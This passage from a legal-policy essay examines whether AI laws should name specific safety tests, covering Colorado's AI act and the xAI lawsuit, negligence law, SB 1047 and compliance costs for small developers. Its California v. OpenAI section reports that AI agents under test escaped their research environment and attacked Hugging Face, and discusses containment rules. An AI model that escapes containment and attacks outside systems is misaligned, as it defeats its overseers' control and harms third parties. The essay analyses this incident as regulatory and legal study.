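Colorado came closest to giving the courts an open-ended duty of care for AI. Its SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers of "high-risk" systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers, the businesses that use the systems, also had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. The law named no test for either group. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but HR Dive (2026) reports that legislators postponed it to June 30.

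xAI sued on April 9. Only one of the six claims in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concerns vagueness, and most of that claim is about the meaning of discrimination. Whose perception of a person's race counts? How far back does "historical discrimination" go? The complaint attacks "reasonable care" in a single sentence, as undefined and uncertain. It also asks how "high-level" a summary of training data has to be, a month after Bernal had accepted the same phrase in California, though Colorado's version came without the list of twelve topics that Bernal relied on.

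The complaint is stronger on arbitrary enforcement. Colorado's attorney general had exclusive power to enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation, and could also write the rules defining its terms. xAI argued that this gave one official nearly unlimited discretion over whom to pursue. The argument has some force, although the attorney general could have reduced the vagueness by writing rules before enforcing the law.

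On April 24 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not that it was vague. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that liability for statistical disparities between groups would push developers to discriminate to even out the numbers. The second is that the law authorised discrimination by exempting systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, note that the department presented its intervention as part of a campaign against "woke ideology".

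With the parties' agreement, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered on April 27 that Colorado's attorney general not begin any investigation or enforcement under SB 24-205 until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction motion that xAI had yet to file. The order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session. Chung gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigating, and did not rule on any of the constitutional claims.

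Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, within three weeks, on May 14. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists what legislators removed, including the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. From January 1, 2027, developers must instead give deployers technical documentation, while deployers must notify consumers and offer human review of some adverse decisions. Legislators responded to complaints about an open-ended duty by dropping it without naming a test in its place, so companies gained certainty mainly because the state now requires less of them.

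This result shouldn't be credited to the vagueness claim. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and a working group he set up released its proposal in mid-March, before xAI sued. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the legislature adopted that proposal nearly word for word. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators along, but it can't have influenced the text much.

The new law also contains open wording. It applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that consumers can get human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

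xAI doesn't seem to have renewed its challenge. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a case record last updated on November 16, shows no injunction motion, no amended complaint and no ruling on vagueness. The deadline is itself a small example of unclear drafting. Chung gave xAI 28 days from the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaced it. Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean 28 days from the new law, or June 11. The words can also mean 28 days from the final rules under the new law, and xAI's silence after June fits that reading better. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the attorney general proposed rules in August and scheduled a hearing for October 26. The rules are due by January 1, 2027, so if the attorney general adopts them on the last day, xAI would have until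 January 29.

### Three specimen duties

These cases allow a guess at how three kinds of testing duty would fare in an American court, assuming each is part of a law that applies only to large developers and carries only civil penalties.

Courts are unlikely to strike down a duty to "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm" over the phrase "reasonable care" alone, because judges and juries have applied that standard in negligence suits for generations. The Supreme Court also said in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a qualitative standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. Much depends on how the law defines the harm. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk and lists its causes, so a developer could still dispute whether a risk was foreseeable, but not whether minor harms count.

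A recent Arkansas case shows that a "reasonable care" standard doesn't always protect a law from a vagueness challenge. Act 901 banned social media designs that a platform knew, or "should have known through the exercise of reasonable care", would cause harms such as a user buying illegal drugs or developing an eating disorder. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the law in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). TechRadar's *"Unconstitutional": Federal judge blocks Arkansas social media safety law* reports that Brooks called it "unconstitutionally vague" and faulted it for not specifying a clear standard of conduct.

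The harms in Act 901 are more concrete than those in California's children's act, so a definite harm may not be enough. But Act 901 used "reasonable care" to describe what a platform should have known about a design's effects on a user, and did not describe what a careful platform would do. Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026) reports a similar outcome for another Arkansas law, which made platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behaviour in minors. By contrast, a duty to take reasonable care in testing concerns the developer's own conduct before release, and a developer that tests carefully has complied even if something later goes wrong. I expect this difference to matter a good deal to a judge, though the Colorado case could have settled the point and didn't.

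The meaning of a duty to "use state-of-the-art evaluations" depends on what the industry does, which is the kind of evidence Bernal wanted to see in the xAI case. A developer's best argument would be that there is no agreed state of the art, and it could call experts who disagree about how many attempts to give a model or how much further training to do. The state would reply by citing the developer's own publications. A company that has advertised its evaluations as state of the art would find it awkward to argue that nobody knows what the phrase means, much as xAI did with "dataset".

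An open-ended testing duty would probably survive a facial challenge, because some conduct plainly violates it. A developer that runs no dangerous-capability tests at all can't claim to be confused about what the law requires. A developer that tested seriously but missed a method published a few weeks before release would have a better chance with an as-applied challenge. Even then, a judge might well avoid the constitutional question by deciding that the developer had not broken the law.

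**"Test for these four dangers and publish the method."** The four dangers here are biological weapons, chemical weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. This is the safest of the three on vagueness because, like AB 2013, it lists subjects and requires the developer to describe something it already knows. It is also the easiest to satisfy with poor work. A developer that gave its model only one attempt at each hacking task, which makes for a low score, would comply as long as it published that fact.

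The duty to publish invites a free-speech claim. In 2024 the same Ninth Circuit panel blocked a part of the California children's act that required businesses to report on the risks their services posed to children. It held that the requirement regulated speech, partly because businesses had to consider what content children might see in order to write the reports. Bernal treated summaries of training data more leniently, as commercial speech, but still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on that issue. A description of a test method, such as the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, is closer to a dataset summary than to an opinion about harm to children. A required statement about how dangerous the model is would be easier to challenge.

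### Uncertainty that is lawful but costly

A law can pass all these vagueness tests and still leave a developer unsure how much testing to do. The Constitution requires fair notice of what a law is about, and courts accept that there will be hard cases near the boundary. Those cases are the expensive ones for a company deciding how much to spend on testing. No judge would strike down a testing duty just because the right budget was hard to find, so the distortions Calfee and Craswell describe can arise under constitutional laws.

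Most complaints about vague AI laws are really about cost. They may be good complaints, but they don't show that a legislature has to name a test. If a court did find a testing duty too vague, legislators could define the harm more precisely, limit the duty to disclosure, give an agency power to issue rules, or abandon the duty as Colorado did. California's approach is even harder to attack for lack of notice, because each large developer writes the framework it must follow.

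The Colorado dispute was expensive even though no court ruled on it. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks many businesses preparing for the June deadline had already adopted procedures that the new law doesn't require. These businesses were unsure whether the original law would survive, as well as what it meant. A named test would have done little to settle whether the law would survive, since it could have answered at most one of xAI's six claims and neither of the Justice Department's.

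## Would a named test protect developers from lawsuits?

People can already sue an AI developer under ordinary American negligence law. Showing that it ran the required test and passed would help a developer defend itself, as supporters of named tests hope, but it usually wouldn't end the case, because courts treat obeying a safety law as evidence of care, not proof of it.

### How negligence law judges a developer's tests

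To win a negligence suit, the injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, not only its customers, and that a developer could plausibly breach it by releasing a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Plaintiffs already make similar claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks argues that the harms he blames on ChatGPT were foreseeable because OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to "curtail safety testing".

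AI executives keep warning about serious harm, which makes it hard to deny that such harm is foreseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over misuse that anyone could foresee, partly because the judges thought such suits undesirable or unmanageable. Courts in two states could therefore reach opposite results about the same model and tests.

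If the harm was foreseeable, the court asks what the developer could have done about it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

P now usually means the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the loss. An extra test that costs $400,000 is then worth running if it cuts the chance of an $80 million loss by more than half a percentage point. Few juries do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same three quantities.

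A developer may reply that it tested as thoroughly as everyone else in the industry. Hand rejected that kind of defence in 1932. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a gale. Radio weather reports would have sent the tugs to shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

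If every frontier developer gave its model one attempt at each hacking task, a plaintiff could still argue that ten attempts would have cost little more and exposed the danger. Industry custom is also weaker evidence than usual here, because only a handful of companies set it. It matters more when a developer falls below it. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

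### Judgment after the harm

Developers have reasonable complaints about letting courts decide how much testing is enough. A final judgment can come years or even decades after a suit is filed, and the vast majority of viable claims settle first, so few rulings exist to guide other developers. Judges and jurors may not understand the technical evidence. Experts can testify, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

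Jurors also know that the accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding in advance, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of a different group, who were told that a flood had occurred, found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning people about hindsight made little difference. In the $400,000 example, a developer could honestly estimate before release that the test would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and a jury could later put the figure at one point.

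Even so, developers won't necessarily pay too much overall. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. And a company can't pay out more than it has, so van der Merwe and colleagues expect tort law to do too little to deter the largest catastrophes. Judging after the harm also has an advantage over a fixed test, because a court can consider the methods available when the developer released the model.

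Negligence law can also discourage testing. A developer that tests for a danger and finds it has created evidence that it knew, so it may prefer not to test, or not to record the result. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks. A named test would impose that requirement for the dangers it covers. This is a good reason to name one, but it mainly benefits the public. A developer that gets a bad score could be in a worse position in court than one that never ran the test.

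### The argument over SB 1047

SB 1047 set off a long public argument about liability in California in 2024. The bill required developers of the largest models to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its final version also required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of such harm. Developers would have chosen their own tests. The attorney general could have sued for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

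Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, campaigned against the bill. Their main complaint about litigation was that a developer would be held responsible for what other people did with its model. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had backed, argued in *Fortune* that no developer can predict every use of a model and that the bill would make developers act defensively. Critics worried most about open models, which anyone can download and modify.

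At least one large developer, however, preferred to be judged after the fact rather than have officials decide its precautions in advance. In July 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked legislators to drop most enforcement before any harm had occurred and instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. The quality of a company's safety plan would be one factor in judging how careful it had been.

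Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that people could already sue developers for negligence. He said the bill was narrower than existing law because only the attorney general could enforce it and it covered only the largest models and the most serious harms. In August he also replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill with "reasonable care", the familiar wording of negligence law.

The bill would have increased developers' exposure even though, as Wiener rightly said, the duty wasn't new. It would have authorized a public plaintiff to seek large penalties and to act on an imminent threat, whereas someone suing for negligence normally has to wait for an injury. It also stated that developers had to guard against their models enabling others to cause catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing while the bill was before the legislature, considered it an open question whether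 existing law required this.

A named test would not have satisfied most of the critics, because they objected to liability for other people's misuse, which a developer could still have faced after passing a test. Newsom's veto didn't settle the argument about lawsuits. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

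### Breaking a safety law and obeying one

If a developer skips a test that the law names and requires, the plaintiff can use the violation to argue negligence. Courts in many states treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption. Under either rule, the plaintiff must still show that the violation caused the injury and that the injury is of the kind the law was meant to prevent.

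A developer can lose a lawsuit for skipping a named test, but running the test doesn't guarantee a successful defence. van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance as "simply evidence of reasonable care, not a safe harbor from liability". Legislators generally set a minimum, and a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more.

Federal regulations have prescribed detailed crash tests for American car makers for decades, but under the statute behind them, passing doesn't exempt a manufacturer from liability in ordinary tort law. In the early 1970s, the required test of a car's fuel system involved only a frontal crash, and the 1972 Ford Pinto met that requirement. When another car hit a Pinto from behind on a California freeway, its fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor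 Co.* found Ford liable under product liability law, which treats compliance much as negligence law does.

Compliance alone is occasionally enough to defeat a lawsuit. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a Spanish-speaking mother gave her baby an aspirin product whose label warned of a dangerous illness only in English. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because federal and state rules required an English warning but not one in any other language. The court accepted that legislators and regulators had dealt with this question and were better placed to answer it. A developer could try the same argument if someone claimed that Protocol C-1, the imaginary hacking test, should have allowed 20 attempts per task instead of ten. The argument would work best in the ordinary situations that the drafters had in mind, and new AI models often won't fit them.

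A legislature can also protect developers expressly. Congress did this for medical devices that go through the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket review, and the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that such approval blocks many state-law suits over a device's safety. An AI law could include a similar clause or a safe harbour, but the protection would come from that provision, not from the test.

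### A model that passes and then causes harm

A hypothetical case shows how little a pass might protect a developer from lawsuits. A law requires developers to run Protocol C-1, a set of 40 tasks that all involve software flaws, and bars the release of any model that solves more than 10. A developer runs the protocol properly, and its model solves eight tasks. The developer then releases the model.

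Six months later, a criminal who can barely program uses the model to impersonate hospital employees. The model writes convincing messages to the help desk and poses as them in live conversations until someone resets a password. The criminal then locks the hospital's records. The hospital loses $80 million and sues the developer.

The developer shows the court its score of eight. The hospital accepts the score but points out that the protocol didn't measure impersonation. It produces the developer's own safety report, which mentioned fraud by impersonation as a risk, and an expert who says that a test for it and a filter to block such requests would have cost $400,000. Under Hand's formula, the developer was careless if these precautions would have cut the risk by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure the reduction that finely, so the jury will have to rely on its impression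 of the experts.

The hospital could still lose if a court decided that the criminal's conduct broke the chain of responsibility, or if the developer showed that the criminal could have got the same result with a competitor's model. Neither defence depends on having passed Protocol C-1.

If the developer had skipped the protocol, the hospital would have an obvious violation to complain about, but running the protocol wouldn't have revealed the danger. The violation therefore didn't cause the loss, and the hospital would still have to prove carelessness about impersonation. A named test affects a negligence suit mainly when the harm is one that the test covers:

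| | Harm the test covers | Harm the test doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skipped the test | Strong evidence of negligence, possibly conclusive | Little help to the plaintiff, because the test would have missed the danger |
| Developer ran the test and passed | Good evidence of care, though a jury may still expect more | Little help to the developer |

Developers would therefore get the most protection from a broad test.

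### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The case is less than three weeks old, so his allegations remain unproven.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, neither of which mentions AI or testing. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, which is roughly something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of many people. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General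 Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

Nearly all the duties that Bonta accuses OpenAI of neglecting are open-ended. He alleges that it developed advanced models without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", and tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. The opening pages don't identify any official protocol that OpenAI should have followed.

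OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, this would be close to a defence of industry custom, which *The T.J. Hooper* suggests wouldn't be decisive. The state may also have good evidence that better precautions were available. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

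A law requiring a hacking test wouldn't have changed much, because Bonta's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests and experiments, not whether it tested its models. He objects that the company removes protections from models during this work, but removing them is often part of elicitation, and Protocol C-1 might well require it.

Such a law could even have given OpenAI a new argument against a nuisance claim. Under California's Civil Code, an act done under the express authority of a statute can't be a nuisance, so OpenAI could have argued that the state had required it to run hacking tests with the safeguards off. But courts read this exception narrowly, and a statute that required the tests would hardly have authorised letting the agents reach other companies' computers.

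The Unfair Competition Law treats compliance much as negligence law does. If OpenAI had skipped a required test, Bonta could have called that an unlawful business practice. But running the test wouldn't have protected the company from an unfairness claim. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another law blocks such a claim only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

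A protocol that specified containment would have made more difference. It could have required a network with no route to the internet, staff watching the agents at all times, and an immediate stop if an agent left its assigned machines. The court would then have had to decide whether OpenAI followed the protocol, which is much easier than deciding whether its monitoring was adequate. OpenAI would also have had a better defence if the agents had escaped even though it followed the protocol. These rules cover how to run a test safely, so they don't depend on whether its score measures danger well.

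The deception claims would have remained whatever the protocol contained. If OpenAI told the public that it kept its experiments under strict control when it didn't, passing a test wouldn't make the statement true.

A named test would affect some other plaintiffs' claims even less. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the National Law Review (2026) lists strict liability among the suit's ten counts, along with negligence and public nuisance. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it took every reasonable precaution, so evidence of careful testing is not a defense.

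Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes executives' warnings at length and alleges that the companies know of "no reliable method" for controlling their systems. A developer that passed every test in a statute could still have to answer that allegation.

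## Do open-ended duties favour large companies over small developers?

A large company can pay lawyers to work out what "adequate" testing means, and it can afford a lawsuit if they guess wrong. A start-up under the same duty needs similar advice but has far less money to pay for it. Critics of open-ended duties argue that a named test would help small developers compete, which is true if the test is cheap. But some useful tests are expensive, and American frontier laws exempt most small developers from testing duties anyway.

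### The fixed-cost argument

The costs of interpreting a vague duty, taking legal advice and designing tests are largely fixed, because a model with ten thousand users can need nearly as much of this work as one with a hundred million.

Suppose this work costs $2 million a year under an open-ended duty. The table compares a developer with $500 million in revenue to one with $10 million. It also includes two named tests that would replace the open-ended duty. All the figures are illustrative.

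| | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended duty | $2 million | 0.4% | 20% |
| Named automated test | $200,000 | 0.04% | 2% |
| Named human trial | $5 million | 1% | 50% |

If the law names the automated test, each company saves $1.8 million, which is 18% of the small company's revenue but only 0.36% of the large one's. The small company's testing cost is still fifty times heavier relative to revenue, because both companies pay the same price and the large one has fifty times the revenue. If the law instead names the human trial, in which volunteers attempt a task such as laboratory work with or without the model's help, the small company pays $3 million a year more than under the vague duty.

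The example assumes that the small company would spend $2 million on testing under the open-ended duty. It might spend only $150,000, either because that is adequate for its model or because nobody checks, in which case even the cheap named test would cost more. Flexibility can also help small firms. The recitals of the EU AI Act call for simplified ways for small companies to comply, which are easier to arrange when the law doesn't prescribe a method.

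A named test wouldn't remove all legal costs either. A developer that passes can still face a negligence suit over a danger the test didn't cover, so it will want a lawyer's opinion on what else to test.

### What evaluations cost to run

Published figures suggest that running an automated test somebody else has designed often costs much less than $200,000. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that running Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, would cost $197 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and less than $2 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices. Ten attempts per task would raise those figures to about $2,000 and $16.

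Tests in which a model works through many steps cost more. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports costs of $166 to about $800 for 300 web-browsing tasks, depending on the model and the software that runs it. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one software-engineering benchmark once costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

Results from a single run are also noisy. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports that running nine models through nine benchmarks once cost about $40,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times, to get a statistically credible result, would cost about $320,000. That is roughly $36,000 per model, so a small developer could run all nine benchmarks eight times on one model and still have most of the $200,000 left.

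It would need the rest to pay people. These figures mostly cover ordinary coding, research and web tasks, and they leave out staff, elicitation and the secure computers that dangerous tests require. But most are based on the prices that model providers charge customers, while a developer testing its own model pays only for the computing power. The critics' cheap test therefore looks plausible, at least for dangers that a developer can test for automatically.

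Tests may not stay this cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has risen even though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen. Evaluators can shrink simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more without changing model rankings much, but according to Hugging Face, they can shrink tests of AI agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 at best. If a law names a cheap test today, its next revision could therefore name an expensive one.

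Human trials already cost far more. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, puts the price of one biology trial at $1.9 million. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices do laboratory work for eight weeks, one group with AI models and the other with only the internet. The trial took a team of four more than a year. A $1.9 million trial would cost the small company in the example 19% of its revenue, almost exactly what it was paying under the vague duty.

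But METR also says that most of the trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Developers could therefore share a trial. If five companies with $500 million each in revenue and one with $10 million split the $1.9 million in proportion to revenue, the small company would pay about $7,600. If they split it equally, the small company would pay about $317,000. The total would be somewhat higher in practice because measuring each model's effect separately would take more participants. Even so, the way developers split the cost could matter more to a small company than whether the law names the test.

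A shared trial would still be slow. METR says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. A start-up that spends $1 million a month would spend nearly $2 million more if it had to wait eight weeks for the result. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are still informative.

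### Does regulation cost small firms more?

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found that compliance does not take a steadily smaller share of spending as firms grow, as it would if fixed costs were all that mattered. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. That share averaged 1.34% on their narrowest definition and 3.33% on their broadest.

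That share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees and then falls. At around that size, it is about 47% greater than for the smallest firms and 18% greater than for the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes. Large firms save money by giving compliance to specialists, as the fixed-cost argument predicts, while the smallest firms are exempt from many requirements. The researchers found no sign that uneven enforcement plays much of a role.

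The result counts against the claim that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most. It counts less against the fixed-cost argument, because the smallest firms seem to pay less mainly where the law exempts them. It also suggests that the burden is heaviest for companies that have just outgrown an exemption, though the 500-employee peak may not apply to AI developers, which can have high revenue and few staff.

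The study leaves out fees to outside lawyers and consultants, whom start-ups may rely on heavily, and doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules. It also can't count companies that regulation discouraged people from founding. Because it adds up the cost of all regulation, it can't show whether a precise rule costs a small firm less than a vague one.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied a law closer to an open-ended testing duty, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, which regulators could enforce from May 2018, requires companies to limit the personal data they process but often lets them decide how. Johnson and colleagues recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 websites used in 2018, for purposes such as advertising, hosting and measuring audiences.

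One week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so vendor concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favour a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems legally safer. Only the second reason would support the argument about vague duties, and the data can't show which reason applied.

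Vendor use and overall concentration had both returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. We can't easily tell how much of the recovery was due to the law, because websites had been adding vendors for years and there was no clean group of unaffected sites to compare them with. The websites were probably unsure how much the law required of them, but they also faced fines based on worldwide revenue. A precise law with the same fines might have produced a similar shift to Google.

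Neither study compares a vague requirement with a clear one. The best evidence on that comes from medical devices. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) finds that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waits 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the company that follows it. Much of the delay seems to arise because neither the company nor the agency knows what evidence will be enough. The novelty of the technology explains little of it.

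The FDA later published guidance for nine kinds of device, setting out what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern found that approval times for later devices then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Firms short of money were 25% to 52% less common among the pioneers than among the followers, as we would expect if uncertainty hurts them more.

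This is good evidence that explicit requirements save time, and weaker evidence that they help small firms in particular. Stern's result on firm size compares pioneers with followers, and doesn't show that small firms gained more from the guidance than large ones did. The FDA was also able to write its guidance after reviewing a first device of each kind, while a test for AI models might have to cover abilities that no model has yet shown.

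A clear requirement can also be too expensive. Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied the effects of the FDA relaxing its rules for some medical devices. Innovation increased, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, but severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase. This suggests that lawmakers who want to help small AI developers should consider the cost of a test as carefully as the clarity of its description. The safety result is harder to apply to AI, because a faulty device injures the patients who use it, while a misused model could harm many people at once.

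### The disputed price of the EU AI Act

The best-known figures on the cost of AI regulation come from a 2021 debate over the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also estimated that a small business with one "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would pay up to €400,000.

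Mueller had based these numbers on a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that he had misused the study's figures. The estimate of a 17% compliance overhead applied only to high-risk systems, assumed to be about a tenth of all AI systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of what the act required. CEPS thought Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. Limiting it to high-risk systems would alone cut €31 billion to about €3 billion.

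The argument over the €400,000 is more relevant to small firms. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its products) would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The upper set-up estimate plus one year's maintenance is roughly Mueller's number. In Khari Johnson's WIRED article, *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that counting this cost would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

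That may well be true of established manufacturers, but a start-up is less likely to have them. For a start-up without them and with revenue of €10 million, the first year would cost between 2.6% and 4% of that revenue. Both sides could be right about different companies, and the average cost they were arguing over is a poor measure of the gap between large and small ones.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still gives 17% and €400,000 as estimates of what compliance might cost, though these figures were based on the 2021 proposal. They don't cover the act's duty to evaluate general-purpose models, which the proposal didn't include, or measure the difference in cost between a named test and an open-ended one. A named test might not have reduced the cost of a quality management system much, since a company would still have to write the procedures and employ someone to follow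 them.

### Who is still exposed?

The $10 million company in the example has no framework or risk-assessment duty in California, New York or Illinois, because all three states impose those duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that state AI bills increase compliance burdens even for small developers with no ties to those states, but that argument is hard to defend for the testing duties in these three laws.

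A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full set of duties at once. The $2 million bill would be only 0.4% of its revenue, which is unlikely to ruin it. But a rival with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.004%, so the cost as a share of revenue can still differ a hundredfold among the companies that the laws cover.

Revenue is also an odd measure of an AI developer's size, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells much. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal law, would instead apply its safety-framework duty to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. That threshold would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but has no revenue, and would still leave out ordinary start-ups.

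Small companies are more exposed in the EU, where the duty to evaluate depends on training compute, not revenue. A company above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The company will probably need evaluation results to support its argument, so it may have to pay for tests to avoid the duty to evaluate. A named test would help because the company would know which results to send.

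Companies that modify someone else's model mostly avoid open-ended duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that is over 3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost far more than a typical start-up spends on adapting a model. New York's original act also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado notes that the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision.

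These exemptions spare small firms, but they also leave gaps in safety. The CCIA, a trade association that represents large technology companies, argues that small entities can build models as risky as those of large developers. Its members would gain if their smaller competitors had the same duties, but the argument has some merit because a distilled model can inherit dangerous abilities along with useful ones. If legislators extended the duties to small developers, the cost of the test would matter much more.

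Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. Many earn little from their models, so the American revenue threshold may exempt them. The EU relieves some open-source developers of paperwork, but not those whose models pose systemic risk. Slow tests are a particular problem for open-weight developers. METR's proposal to run human trials separately from releases assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards later if a trial goes badly, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A law that relied on human trials would therefore have to make open-weight developers wait for the result, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers could release first.

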